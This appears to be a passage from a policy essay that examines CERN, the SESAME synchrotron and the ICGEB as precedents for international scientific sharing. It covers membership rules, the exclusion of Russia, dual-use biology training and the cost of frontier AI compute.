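User counts are a fairly good measure of capacity at home, because a Pakistani physicist who takes a job at a German university is counted under Germany. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, users from Pakistani institutes rose from 30 to 35 and from Indian ones from 145 to 158, by the later count in CERN (2025). For the seven countries that were regular associates throughout, the total rose by 11%, compared with 3% for the countries that were full members at both dates. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only one year, and the associates started with so few users that the 11% rise was only 43 people.

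CERN also requires countries to show a base in physics before it admits them, so an associate country's healthy physics community may predate its membership. India, the clearest case, signed a cooperation agreement in 1991 and decided in 1996 to help build the LHC and two of its detectors, according to CERN. It became an associate 21 years later. Indian institutes in Kolkata and Mumbai also run computing centres that process LHC data for scientists elsewhere. This organisational capacity is in India, but most of it came from building and running parts of the experiments, which India began long before it paid dues.

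Cyprus became an associate member in 2016 as a step towards full membership, but it had few physicists. A CERN task force that visited in 2022 found that Cyprus had met its obligations, but that its physics community needed to grow and get more money before full membership would benefit both sides. In 2024 Cyprus asked to become an ordinary associate member instead, and the CERN Council approved the request in its *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025). Cypriot institutes had 14 CERN users at the end of 2023 and 12 a year later.

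Latvia's industry representative at CERN makes the same point in Research Latvia's *Science Grows*, saying that money isn't enough and that a country also needs the scientific capacity to use its place.

The posts are in Geneva. Citizens of associate countries get only limited-term contracts, so CERN can't keep them permanently as it can citizens of full member states. This may send some of them home with useful experience, while others will take jobs elsewhere in Europe. To find out which is more common, CERN would have to trace former staff and students from associate countries and ask whether they still do research and where. Associate status seems to help a country that already has working research groups and a budget for them, but it has not been shown to create either.

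### Excluding Russia

Russia never became an associate member, although the Council authorised talks on associate membership in 2013. It was an observer, with a cooperation agreement and a large community of physicists at CERN. The Council suspended Russia's observer status after Russia invaded Ukraine, an associate member, in February 2022. It later decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024.

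The break was not complete. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, although it suspended that institute's observer status too. Russian physicists employed by institutes in other countries could also continue their work with CERN, so the exclusion applied to Russian institutions rather than to all Russians.

Even so, CERN lost many users. Russian institutes had 779 at the end of 2023, about 6% of the total. Only the United States, Italy, Germany, Britain and France had more. The ten countries that were associates when the agreement with Russia ended, including two preparing for full membership, had 581 combined. Russia paid no annual dues, so the loss mainly affected the experiments, which had to replace specialists who had built and maintained parts of the detectors.

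Excluding the Russian institutes was also politically damaging for a laboratory that describes its purpose as "Science for Peace", an ideal that SESAME took from it. Keeping them would have been damaging too, because Ukrainian physicists worked in the same collaborations.

CERN's exclusion of Russia shows that a science institution can shut out a major scientific power. But full exclusion took more than two and a half years, and it did not lead Russia to end the war in Ukraine. Russian scientists could still read the results, because CERN publishes them openly. The threat of exclusion might work better against a state that cared more about the laboratory and less about the policy in dispute.

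The Council could end the link with Russia by letting an agreement expire. Removing an associate member would be harder, because the standard terms run indefinitely and the Council can end them only when the country stops meeting the criteria or breaches its obligations to CERN. Breaking an unrelated arms treaty would not obviously count as either. Founders of a shared laboratory who wanted to expel states for breaking a risk agreement would need to make compliance a condition of membership from the start.

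## A shared laboratory among rival states: SESAME in Jordan

SESAME, the synchrotron laboratory near Amman, hasn't excluded any member for fighting another. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025 and again in February 2026, and both were still members in July 2026. CERN, by contrast, ended its links with Russian institutes after Russia invaded Ukraine.

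SESAME's supporters hope that a laboratory run jointly by rival states will build science in the region and improve relations between their governments. The laboratory could achieve either aim without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### Many experiments on one ring

SESAME's magnets steer electrons round a ring 133 metres in circumference. When an electron changes direction, the electric field around it cannot adjust instantly, so some of the field's energy carries straight on as a cone of light. Chris Llewellyn Smith, the British physicist who became president of SESAME's Council in 2008, explains this in *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (The National, 2026).

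Beamlines carry light from different points on the ring to separate experimental stations, so one group can study a battery while another examines an ancient tooth. SESAME has five working beamlines and room for more than 20 (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, *SESAME*, 2025). Research subjects range from new catalysts to polluted soil beside a Jordanian steelworks.

This arrangement suits rivals, because an Israeli group and an Iranian group can use the same machine without working on the same project.

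### From a German gift to the first users

In 1997 Germany was planning to close BESSY I, a synchrotron in Berlin. A physicist named Voss suggested giving it to the Middle East instead of scrapping it, according to Science|Business' *Open Sesame*. Sergio Fubini, an Italian theorist who had been promoting Arab–Israeli scientific cooperation, took up the idea with Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN. The German government agreed to donate the parts if someone else paid to dismantle and ship them. UNESCO eventually did, CERN Courier reported.

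Delegates at a UNESCO meeting in Paris in June 1999 set up an interim council, and Jordan beat five other countries to host the laboratory. UNESCO's executive board approved the laboratory in May 2002, and it formally came into existence in April 2004, once enough members had joined.

That year the planners decided to build a new, more powerful main ring and to use the BESSY I parts only to feed electrons into it. This made SESAME a much better light source, but the donated parts now made up less of the machine. The members had joined without expecting to pay for construction. When Llewellyn Smith arrived in 2008, he found a design and a building "but no money to put anything in it".

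In March 2012, Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each promised $5 million on top of their regular dues. Llewellyn Smith thinks Egypt would probably have done the same if the responsible minister had not changed during the negotiations, after the 2011 uprisings. The promises encouraged the European Union and Italy to give more. The table shows the main contributions that Lausi and colleagues, CERN Courier and SESAME have reported.

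| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Germany | parts of BESSY I, beamline components |
| UNESCO | dismantling and shipping of BESSY I |
| Jordan | land, $12 million for construction, $5 million for equipment |
| Israel and Turkey | $5 million each for equipment |
| Iran | $5 million promised, none delivered |
| European Union | €5 million for magnets, €6 million for a beamline, 5 million Jordanian dinars (about $7 million) for a solar plant |
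| Italy | €1 million for the ring's accelerating cavities, a guest house, beamline components |
| Switzerland and Britain | beamline components |

Heavy snow brought down the building's roof in December 2013. The following year, engineers tested the booster (the smaller ring that feeds the main one) in the open air and covered it with plastic sheeting when it wasn't running. King Abdullah II opened the laboratory in May 2017, and the first users came in July 2018, 21 years after Voss's suggestion.

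In 2017, The Independent's *Landmark Jordanian science centre hopes to bring scientists from Iran, Israel* put SESAME's total cost at about $100 million. Members are known to have contributed about $27 million in cash beyond their annual dues, so supporters outside the region probably supplied much of the rest in money or equipment.

### Rules for members that do not recognise each other

Among SESAME's members, Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, and Israel does not recognise a Palestinian state. Egypt and Iran cut diplomatic ties in 1979, according to PBS's *New Middle Eastern Particle Accelerator's Motto is "Science for Peace"*. The annex to SESAME's statutes, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, carefully names the Palestinian member as "PLO for the benefit of the Palestinian Authority".

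The Council follows CERN's model. Each member and UNESCO's representative has one vote. The budget, the choice of director and the admission of most new members need a two-thirds majority. If all nine votes are cast, six are enough, so neither Israel nor Iran can block a decision alone.

Expelling a member is much harder, because all the others must agree that it has failed in its obligations. Those obligations mainly concern dues and the independence of the staff, and bombing another member does not breach them. The statutes also forbid secret or military research and require SESAME to make its results available, which presumably makes it easier for a government to tolerate an enemy's scientists there.

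According to SESAME's *General Information*, staff check that a proposed experiment is feasible, and then an independent international panel judges its scientific merit. The governments therefore don't have to bargain over beam time. The panel had approved 294 of 572 proposals by 2023, according to SESAME's news page *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory* (2026).

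Turkey has partly departed from this principle. A Turkish consortium is paying for the sixth beamline, and Turkish users will have some of its time to themselves. A task force is considering an African beamline on similar terms. Reserved time gives governments a better reason to pay, but a weaker proposal from a paying country may then get time ahead of a better one from elsewhere.

SESAME needed a site that all the members' scientists could enter, and Jordan had diplomatic relations with all the founding members. Eliezer Rabinovici, an Israeli physicist and vice-president of the Council, said that a site in Israel would have been a problem for scientists from countries without diplomatic relations with Israel (interview reported in United with Israel's *Israel and Iran cooperate with other Middle Eastern countries on major scientific*). Jordan is still harder for some scientists to reach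 than for others. The German broadcaster DW described how checkpoints and sudden road closures can make a Palestinian scientist's trip to her own university unpredictable, even before she tries to cross a border.

### Unpaid dues and the electricity bill

SESAME's annual budget is $6.6 million, and its members typically pay only a fraction of it. Iran alone owes $10.5 million in regular dues, more than one and a half times the annual budget, because sanctions have stopped it from paying. The sanctions also blocked its special $5 million contribution. The United States and the European Union, which are observers at SESAME, have both imposed sanctions on Iran, so some of the laboratory's supporters have also made its finances worse.

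Under the statutes, a member loses its vote when it owes more than the current year's dues, and loses its membership after four consecutive years without paying. The Council can waive both penalties if the cause is beyond the member's control. It presumably did so for Iran, but SESAME still has to pay its staff without the missing dues. It has 69 staff, which Llewellyn Smith says is not enough. In its plan for 2024–2028, SESAME said it needed $5.9 million for critical work, including support laboratories and repairs to the fire alarms.

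The cost of electricity could have closed SESAME, but in February 2019 the laboratory switched on an EU-funded solar plant. *Environmental sustainability in basic research* (2023) explains that the plant feeds Jordan's grid and SESAME gets credit for the power. By Llewellyn Smith's figures, the plant had saved SESAME $22.6 million by 2026, more than three times the EU's contribution. The savings average about $3.2 million a year, nearly half the annual budget, and he says SESAME could not operate without the plant.

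Lausi and colleagues report that Pakistan told SESAME it was inclined to leave, but they don't give its reason. Pakistan was still a member in July 2026.

### Killings and wars

In January 2010 a remote-controlled bomb killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physicist at Tehran University who sat on SESAME's Council. Iranian state media blamed the United States and Israel, and the US government called the accusation "absurd" (Physics World's *Fear grips Iranian academics*). Later that year an attack killed Majid Shahriari, who had advised the project. Fereydoon Abbasi, a member of Iran's advisory committee on SESAME, survived an assassination attempt in 2010 but died in Israeli strikes on 13 June 2025, according to *Assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists*.

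All three had links to SESAME, but Physics World found no clear reason why the attackers had chosen them. Shahriari and Abbasi were nuclear specialists, and Israel targeted more than a dozen leading Iranian nuclear academics in June 2025. Nuclear work is therefore a likelier reason for the attacks on those two than SESAME. It is a weaker explanation for the killing of Alimohammadi, who was a particle physicist.

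The Council was meeting in Cairo on 31 May 2010 when Israeli commandos intercepted a Turkish ship taking aid to Gaza. Llewellyn Smith calls the incident the most serious political threat to SESAME's work, apart from sanctions, and credits the Turkish delegate with calming the meeting.

The recent wars damaged science in both Israel and Iran while both countries were members of SESAME. In June 2025 an Iranian missile destroyed laboratories at Israel's Weizmann Institute, which estimated the damage at $300–500 million (Avaz's *Iran pogodio najvažniji izraelski naučno-istraživački institut*). An Iranian official said that later US and Israeli attacks had damaged 44 scientific and higher education centres (state broadcaster Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers, causing nearly $2 billion in losses*, 2026). Israel also targeted Iranian scientists, according to an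 Israeli security source who listed "people working in laboratories" among the targets (Salem and Shalev's *Before winding down the war*, 2026).

Llewellyn Smith and AsiaNews' *SESAME* both report that SESAME kept operating. There may still have been some disruption. Ankara University's *SESAME call for proposals announcement* (2025) gave October 2026 as the start of the next user period, but PaN-Training's *SESAME call for proposals* later gave January 2027. The war or an ordinary technical or financial problem might explain the delay.

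Germany became an associate member in September 2026. The Jordanian news site Khaberni called it the first state with that status, so Iraq had presumably not completed the process, although the Council approved its request in 2023. In October, SESAME hosted a meeting on how to keep research going during conflicts, and academics from a Palestinian university took part (Wattan News Agency, *من مركز SESAME*, 2026).

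This is good evidence that hostile governments can own and run a laboratory together, but weaker evidence that their scientists meet there. Llewellyn Smith counts 2,315 registered users, including 1,893 who work in the eight member states, but he does not break them down by member. If nearly all of those 1,893 were in Jordan and Turkey, Israelis and Iranians might rarely meet at the beamlines.

SESAME also requires very little of its members. They don't have to stop a weapons programme or accept inspections at home, so its survival doesn't show that rivals would accept such restraints to keep access to a laboratory.

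### What the laboratory has added to the region's science

SESAME's users had published 84 papers by 2023, 133 by March 2025 and more than 170 by July 2026. The first 84 appeared in respectable journals with an average impact factor of 5.4, meaning that a recent article in them typically gets about five citations a year.

Lausi and colleagues report 1,038 proposals from 45 countries and say reviewers generally approve 50–60%. That implies roughly 520 to 620 approved projects, or about four or five projects for each paper published by March 2025. The eventual number of papers per project should be higher, because many experiments were too recent to have led to a paper.

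Some of these scientists would have used a synchrotron elsewhere. There are about fifty in the world, but time on the better ones is hard to get. One user told Horizons (*Can research bring peace to the Middle East*, 2024) that SESAME was less advanced than SOLEIL, a French synchrotron where they had also worked, but more accessible. An Israeli scientist welcomed being able to drive to SESAME instead of flying with sensitive equipment (Symmetry's *Shining with possibility*). SESAME therefore adds most for people who could not have got time on a synchrotron abroad or afforded the journey, and the total number of papers doesn't show how many of its users are in that position.

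European programmes trained SESAME's staff and future users during construction, and SESAME now trains others, including Africans. Lausi and colleagues say the quality of proposals keeps improving as a result of this training.

Turkey's beamline, the first that a member has built, is some sign of stronger organisations too. National support for science looks weaker, since members with small science budgets struggle to pay their dues and foreign donors supplied most of the first five beamlines. One of SESAME's official aims is to reverse brain drain, but neither Llewellyn Smith nor Lausi and colleagues say where the people it trained now work.

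### Relations between governments

Members hoped that SESAME would also improve relations between their countries, but there is almost no evidence that it has. Lausi and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with SESAME, write that this objective "remains elusive".

The war between Israel and Iran is a severe test of whether SESAME improves relations between its members, since a laboratory with a budget of $6.6 million could not be expected to prevent a war. Israel and Jordan, which have had a peace treaty since 1994, are a fairer test, but their relations have worsened. In February 2026 Jordanian officials said that a 2021 agreement for 50 million cubic metres of Israeli water a year had expired without renewal, which halved Israel's water exports to Jordan (The National's *Jordan embarks on $5.8 billion water project to reduce shortages* (2026)).

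Political events have affected SESAME, but nobody has pointed to a government that softened a policy because of it. Sanctions cut the laboratory's income, and a change of minister in Egypt probably cost it $5 million. Relations among its members might still have been worse without it.

SESAME's founders took CERN as their precedent, but CERN is weak evidence that a laboratory can bring about peace, because the western European countries that founded it had already stopped fighting and chosen to cooperate. SESAME's members have tried to share a laboratory while some of their conflicts continue.

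Contact may still change individuals' attitudes. Llewellyn Smith retells a story about Pakistani technicians at CERN who objected to working with Israelis, but said after a few weeks that the Israelis were skilled and "nice guys". They were working on the same experiment, whereas many groups at SESAME work separately and meet mainly over meals in the guest house. To test whether visits to SESAME change attitudes, the laboratory could survey applicants before and after their visits and compare them with applicants who didn't get beam time. Even if the visitors' attitudes clearly improved, scientists don't decide whether their countries go to war.

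## Training in a dual-use science: the ICGEB

The ICGEB, the international centre for genetic engineering, teaches a dual-use science, one with both peaceful and harmful uses. Someone who has learned to grow bacteria in bulk for a vaccine has also learned part of what a weapons programme needs. By contrast, users at SESAME learn to study materials with intense light, which would be of little help to anyone building a weapon.

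### Why developing countries wanted a centre

In the 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another, and companies soon began to patent the results. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries build industry, called a meeting of experts in February 1981 to discuss what this meant for those countries. Later that year six scientists toured 16 countries and wrote UNIDO's *The Establishment of an International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB)* (1981). Two of the six, Herbert Boyer and Ananda Chakrabarty, knew the commercial side well. Boyer had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, and Chakrabarty had engineered the oil-eating bacterium at issue in the 1980 US Supreme Court ruling that allowed patents on living organisms.

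They found a great shortage of trained people nearly everywhere. They also reported that developing countries feared a trend towards "secrecy and monopoly", which would make the technology expensive or put it out of reach. Companies also had little reason to work on problems that mattered mainly to poor countries. Tanzania, for instance, needed ways to make fuel, food and fertiliser on a small scale in many places.

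The experts cited the ICTP as a precedent for a centre that would accumulate experience and share it freely. When governments met in Belgrade in December 1982, a few preferred a network of existing institutes, much as Penney had preferred fellowships to a centre in Trieste. Most replied that a network would achieve little without a centre, according to UNIDO's *Report* (1983). The experts had already pointed out that many developing countries had no institutes that could join a network.

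### Eight bids and two sites

The Belgrade meeting wanted the centre to be in a developing country if one had suitable conditions, and sent a committee of scientists to inspect the candidates. UNIDO's *Report of the Selected Committee* (1983) advised that Belgium, Italy or Thailand could host it. The committee thought it "too early" for India because they saw little advanced molecular biology around New Delhi and researchers there had trouble importing enzymes and radioactive chemicals. Trieste wasn't strong in genetic engineering either, and the nearest active group was 400 km away in Pavia, but the city had supported the ICTP well and was offering a lot of money.

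By the time ministers met in Madrid in September 1983, there were eight bidders.

| Bidder | Known offer | Committee's view | Outcome in 1983–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | $18.5 million | suitable | not chosen |
| Bulgaria | – | bid too late to assess | offered an affiliated centre instead |
| India | $8 million for equipment | too early | host, in New Delhi |
| Italy | $40 million | suitable | host, in Trieste |
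| Pakistan | $0.7 million added for equipment | not yet suitable | voted against the decision |
| Spain | $15 million interest-free loan added | not assessed | rejected the decision |
| Thailand | $19 million | suitable | said it would reconsider its offer |
| Tunisia | $27.2 million | bid too late to assess | withdrew its offer |

Italy doubled its offer at the meeting and set aside about $10 million of the increase for affiliated centres in developing countries. The ministers still could not agree on a site, but twenty-five countries signed the centre's statutes and left the choice to a preparatory committee (UNIDO, 1983).

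In January 1984 that committee voted for two sites, Trieste and New Delhi. One delegation complained in a letter published by UNIDO (1984) that it and several others had been absent from the vote. The full meeting reconvened in Vienna in April. Italy sent 18 people, including Paolo Budinich, who had brought the ICTP to Trieste.

According to UNIDO's *Report* (1984), 13 of the 25 countries in the room supported the two sites, three opposed them, two abstained and seven refused to take part or stayed neutral. Egypt argued that the vote was invalid because only 12 delegations had brought documents authorising them to bind their governments. India replied that Egypt's delegation hadn't brought any. The president got round the problem by opening a protocol for signature without another vote, and ten countries signed it.

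Having two sites made political sense because it combined Italy's money with a host in the developing world. But the choice went against the scientists' advice on India and passed over Thailand, the only developing country they had recommended. The centre also lost Tunisia's $27.2 million. The losing bidders could hope to become affiliated centres, and the governing board could later promote some of these to full sites. The third full site opened in Cape Town about two decades later.

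### Ten years to enter into force

The statutes entered into force on 3 February 1994, according to the United Nations treaty record, more than ten years after the Madrid meeting. The record contains no explanation for the delay, but there are some likely reasons. Several signatories had lost the contest or objected to how it ended. Contributions were to be voluntary for the first five years, and UNIDO's director had warned in Madrid that this could delay the centre unless someone made a large initial contribution. Sweden offered a million kronor a year for three years, on condition that enough other donors shared the cost, but declined to join for the time being. Canada decided to build a national centre instead.

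Ratification was also less urgent because UNIDO had opened the laboratories without waiting for it. The biologist Arturo Falaschi, who had been in Italy's delegation in Vienna, took charge of 900 square metres outside Trieste. Bono's *UN Opens Trieste Biotech Lab* reported plans for 30 scientists, 20 postdoctoral researchers and 40 technicians at each of the two sites.

### The centre today

By May 2023 the ICGEB had almost 70 member countries and 45 laboratories, according to Engineering News' *International genetic engineering and biotechnology body holds top level meeting in SA*. *International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, puts its 2023 budget at about €60 million and its staff at more than 600. If those figures are right, the ICGEB would be considerably larger than the ICTP.

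The ICGEB's research grants go to scientists who hold posts in member states, except Italy. A grant is worth up to €25,000, according to MESA's *ICGEB Call for Applications*, so it might pay for chemicals and part of a student's time but would not equip a laboratory. According to ICGEB, each country may put forward three standard applications per round, plus two for "return grants" for researchers aged 40 or under who are coming home from abroad. These address brain drain more directly than the ICTP's associateships do, since the money is tied to going back. It is harder to know whether the recipients would have returned without the grant.

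African scientists have received 350 fellowships and 110 grants since the Cape Town site opened 20 years ago, according to ICGEB's *Landmark Board Session Highlights Scientific Growth and Global Expansion*. That is about 18 fellowships a year for the whole continent, or roughly one per country every three years. The programme is useful for the people who get in, but too small to change many national systems.

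The ICGEB makes much larger claims for B-INOC, a project in Ethiopia. Its *Science Reaching People* describes the project as the foundation of a new industry, with thousands of jobs and better food security for hundreds of thousands of people. If true, that is a remarkable return on a research grant. But a new industry also needs investors, workers and customers, so, as with CGIAR's wheat, it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the research.

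The centre also transfers technology to its members, and its statutes require it to keep in close contact with industry. A complete transfer for a biological medicine, which is made by living cells, includes the engineered cells, instructions for growing them, a method for purifying the product and tests to check it. A published paper rarely provides all of this. The firm's staff usually have to practise the process with people who already know it, which is why hands-on training is valuable and also why it could be dangerous.

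### How training could help misuse

The argument that training is dangerous starts from the fact that a vaccine factory and a weapons programme both need people who can keep a microbe alive and grow a lot of it without infecting themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 takes account of this overlap by banning biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a tank of bacteria is legal depends on what it is for.

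The overlap varies from one technique to another, though. Foot-and-mouth disease was costing Argentina about $2 billion a year in 1981, and UNIDO's experts noted that engineered bacteria could now make the part of the virus that a vaccine needs. These bacteria were safe to handle on a large scale, and a factory using them wouldn't have to grow the live virus. Genetic engineering removes a hazard here, although the workers still learn to run large tanks.

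The next step in the argument is that training gives the skills to people who would otherwise lack them. Suppose a centre trains 1,000 people, of whom 800 would have learned the same things at a university. It has then added 200 people who can do useful research, and the same 200 could in principle misuse what they know. A supporter of the centre therefore can't claim that its training was indispensable to development but made no difference to the risk. A critic can't claim the opposite. (Political scientists have a similar dispute about whether civilian nuclear assistance has helped to spread nuclear weapons.)

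Governments that wanted biological weapons have found trained people without the ICGEB's help. The Soviet observer in Vienna praised the planned centre as a tool for developing countries while his government secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of the convention. Iraq, whose delegate asked for the roll-call vote at the same meeting, revived its biological weapons programme soon afterwards, and one of the programme's leading scientists had taken her doctorate in Britain. But both states had money and universities. Training could make more difference to a poorer government, or to a small group with nowhere else to learn.

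Sharing the training could raise or lower the risk of misuse. A centre with almost 70 members widens access by admitting people whom a national laboratory might turn away. But those people work alongside colleagues from other countries, who can see what they work on and may notice if somebody asks odd questions. A government that trained the same people at home could keep all of it secret. However, colleagues can watch a fellow only while she is at the centre, and she keeps the knowledge long after she leaves.

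### What safeguards could catch

Some of the ICGEB's ordinary grant rules extend this visibility a little. An official in the applicant's country sees the full application and has to endorse it, and projects must include collaborators abroad. ICGEB's *CRP Guidelines 2025* (2025) bar a group from applying again until the centre has evaluated its earlier projects and found them satisfactorily concluded.

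These rules are presumably meant to share out the money fairly and maintain the quality of the science, but they would also make it harder for a scientist acting alone to hide a dangerous project. They offer much less protection against a government, because the endorsing official works for it. A government with a secret weapons programme is unlikely to ask an international centre for €25,000 to fund it. It is more likely to send people to train on a harmless project and then employ them in the weapons programme.

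A code of conduct is meant to influence what scientists do after they leave. At the convention's review conference in 2016, China and Pakistan proposed a model code drafted by scholars at Tianjin University. The InterAcademy Partnership (2022), a global network of science academies, then worked with Tianjin and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to turn it into guidelines, in contact with the American and Chinese governments. It is encouraging that those two governments could co-operate on this. A code can help a well-meaning researcher recognise a risky experiment, but someone who intends harm will ignore it. A centre that trains young scientists from dozens of countries would be a good place to teach such a code.

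Any of these safeguards would be hard to evaluate by counting misuse. If one trained scientist in 100,000 would misuse the skills and a centre trains 5,000, the expected number of cases is 0.05, so there is about a 95% chance of seeing none even without safeguards. An evaluator would learn more from how often reviewers changed or refused a project on safety grounds, and from whether fellows spotted more of the dangers in sample experiments after a course than before it.

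### Article X

In Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and to avoid hampering one another's development. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Since the same equipment can serve both purposes, a government can cite Article III when it refuses to export a fermentation tank, and the government that wanted to buy it can object under Article X.

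Article X sets no sum of money and names no body to carry it out, so it is hard to tell when a country has broken it. The convention has no equivalent of the IAEA. Kazakhstan proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety at the 2022 review conference, according to the UN disarmament office's page for the meeting, *Biological Weapons Convention Ninth Review Conference* (UNODA, 2022). In a paper submitted to the same conference, Cuba argued that the American embargo violates Article X.

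How to implement Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is still unsettled half a century after the convention took effect. Revill and Garzón Maceda edited *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) for the UN's disarmament research institute. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists measures on co-operation under Article X first among its seven topics, ahead of compliance and verification.

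The ICGEB trains scientists from developing countries, pays for their research and passes on technology, which is much of what Article X promises. But its founders don't seem to have created it to fulfil that article. The reports of the Madrid and Vienna meetings never mention the convention. The closest they come is a resolution inviting countries to join and promote the "peaceful use" of genetic engineering.

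It also serves a different set of countries, since more than half of the convention's nearly 190 parties are outside the ICGEB. The United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany had a great deal of biotechnology to share in 1983, but none of them signed the centre's statutes in Madrid. Italy did, and has since paid for much of the sharing. The centre also couldn't settle a complaint like Cuba's. Cuba helped to found the ICGEB and its scientists can train there, but the training doesn't help them buy equipment blocked by an embargo.

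A state joins the ICGEB by becoming a party to its statutes, which is separate from joining the weapons convention. The training therefore gives a government no particular reason to join or obey the convention. In the inequality set out earlier, *b₀* equals *b*. The members could change this by admitting only states that comply with the convention, but they would need a way to establish who complies, and the convention has no inspectors. They would also lose sight of the scientists they had most reason to watch, because a state under suspicion would have to train its biologists elsewhere.

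## Why theoretical physics is cheaper to share than AI

A theorist who visits the ICTP needs a desk, a library and colleagues. A biologist at the ICGEB also needs a laboratory, and a physicist at CERN needs an accelerator. AI research ranges from work a student can do on a laptop to work that uses as much electricity as a city, so the cost of a shared AI institution depends on which kind of research it is meant to share.

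Here, the cost of sharing a science means the spending needed before one more researcher can contribute at its frontier. This covers four things: people (their training, travel and salaries), literature (papers, books and anything else researchers share and build on, such as seed samples or computer code), equipment, and renewal, which means keeping the other three up to date.

| | Theoretical physics | Crop breeding | Frontier AI |
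|---|---|---|---|
| People | physicists, who visit for weeks at a time | breeders and field staff | engineers, whom companies pay very well |
| Literature | papers and e-books | seed samples, mostly free | papers and open-weight models, but few details of the best models |
| Equipment | a desk and modest computing | fields, seed stores, laboratories | about $7 billion of hardware (March 2025) |
| Renewal | another visit | a new variety when resistance fails | a bigger machine every year or two |

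### Theory, crop breeding and frontier models

Roederer argued that mathematics and theoretical physics need little costly infrastructure, so a country with little money can gain recognition in mathematics fairly quickly. The ICTP still works on a small scale. According to its *Strategic Plan Appendices* (2025), its particle physics and cosmology section has seven full-time scientists, 11 postdoctoral researchers and 14 doctoral students, and works with about 40 associates. The centre's library users, in Trieste and abroad, downloaded e-books 133,000 times in 2024. On an annual budget of €30 million, the centre receives more than 5,000 visitors, which works out to less than €6,000 per visitor, even counting its own scientists' salaries.

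Crop breeding costs more than theoretical physics because a breeder needs land, people to work it and about ten years to produce a variety. CGIAR's estimated funding of $690 million for 2026 averages about $53 million for each of its 13 centres, roughly 50% more than the ICTP's budget. But a country can start small by testing a centre's seed on a few plots.

It is much harder to start small with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 machines that companies and governments use for AI. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, though such estimates can be off by a factor of three. The hardware cost of the leading machines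 was growing by a factor of 1.9 each year. If that has continued, the hardware for the leading machine in autumn 2026 cost about $18 billion.

AI differs most from theoretical physics in its need to keep replacing hardware. The performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, so at that rate the world's top machine would have only about 1% of the performance of the new leader five years later. The ICTP writes off its computers over four years. On that schedule, Colossus would cost $1.75 billion a year in hardware alone, about 50 times the ICTP's annual budget.

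### Where the compute is

By Pilz and colleagues' count, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so one large missing machine could shift these shares, but they checked the shares against other sources and think the figures are broadly right. The American lead over China is about fivefold in calculations at 16-bit precision, but nearly eightfold in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, because the H100 measure uses the lowest precision each chip supports.

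Governments and universities owned about 60% of the capacity in 2019 but only about 15% in 2025. The largest public machine, El Capitan at an American government laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance. A shared institution that relied on governments would therefore be trying to keep up with companies whose capacity has been growing faster than governments'.

Supercomputers were already concentrated in a few countries before the AI boom. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses *Top500*, a ranking of the world's fastest machines, to show that the top 5% of countries held 58% of computing capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023. The gaps within Asia are also wide. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists 28 V100 chips, a type common in 2019, in Thailand's TARA system and 6,128 much newer H200s in Japan's ABCI 3.0. Judging by Pilz and colleagues'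 figures for whole machines, one chip in Colossus does about seven times the work of a V100, so TARA's AI chips together do about as much work as four of Colossus's 200,000.

Researchers can rent computing from companies over the internet, so they don't have to live near the machines they use. But according to a 2024 study cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent computing to customers), and only 30 of them offer the graphics chips that AI needs. A scientist elsewhere can still rent from abroad if her university has foreign currency and a good connection. Some African universities will have another option. The University of Cape Town is building a cluster for African AI researchers, according to its announcement, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026).

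### What the ICTP's budget would buy

Suppose the ICTP cancelled its courses, dismissed its staff and spent all €30 million on renting chips. At $1.17 to the euro, it would have about $35 million. An H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, so it could afford

$35 million ÷ $2.35 ≈ 15 million chip-hours.

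That is about 1,700 chips running day and night for a year. At its March 2025 size, Colossus would provide the same number of chip-hours in about three days.

The result depends heavily on the price. The last two prices in the table come from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, which checked price lists.

| Price of an H100-hour | Chip-hours for $35 million | Chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70, one-year contract, October 2025 | 20.6 million | 2,350 |
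| $2.35, one-year contract, March 2026 | 14.9 million | 1,700 |
| $3.99, list price at Lambda and Runpod, October 2026 | 8.8 million | 1,000 |
| $5.97, prepaid blocks from Amazon, October 2026 | 5.9 million | 670 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rise in contract prices alone would have reduced the chip-hours the institution could buy by more than a quarter. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to soaring demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to AI companies that had just raised money. A public body with a fixed annual budget would struggle to bid against those companies.

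Meetings look cheap next to computing at these prices. The ICTP and a South African institute together contributed €11,500 to a symposium with six panels of speakers. The same sum would rent eight H100 GPUs for about a month.

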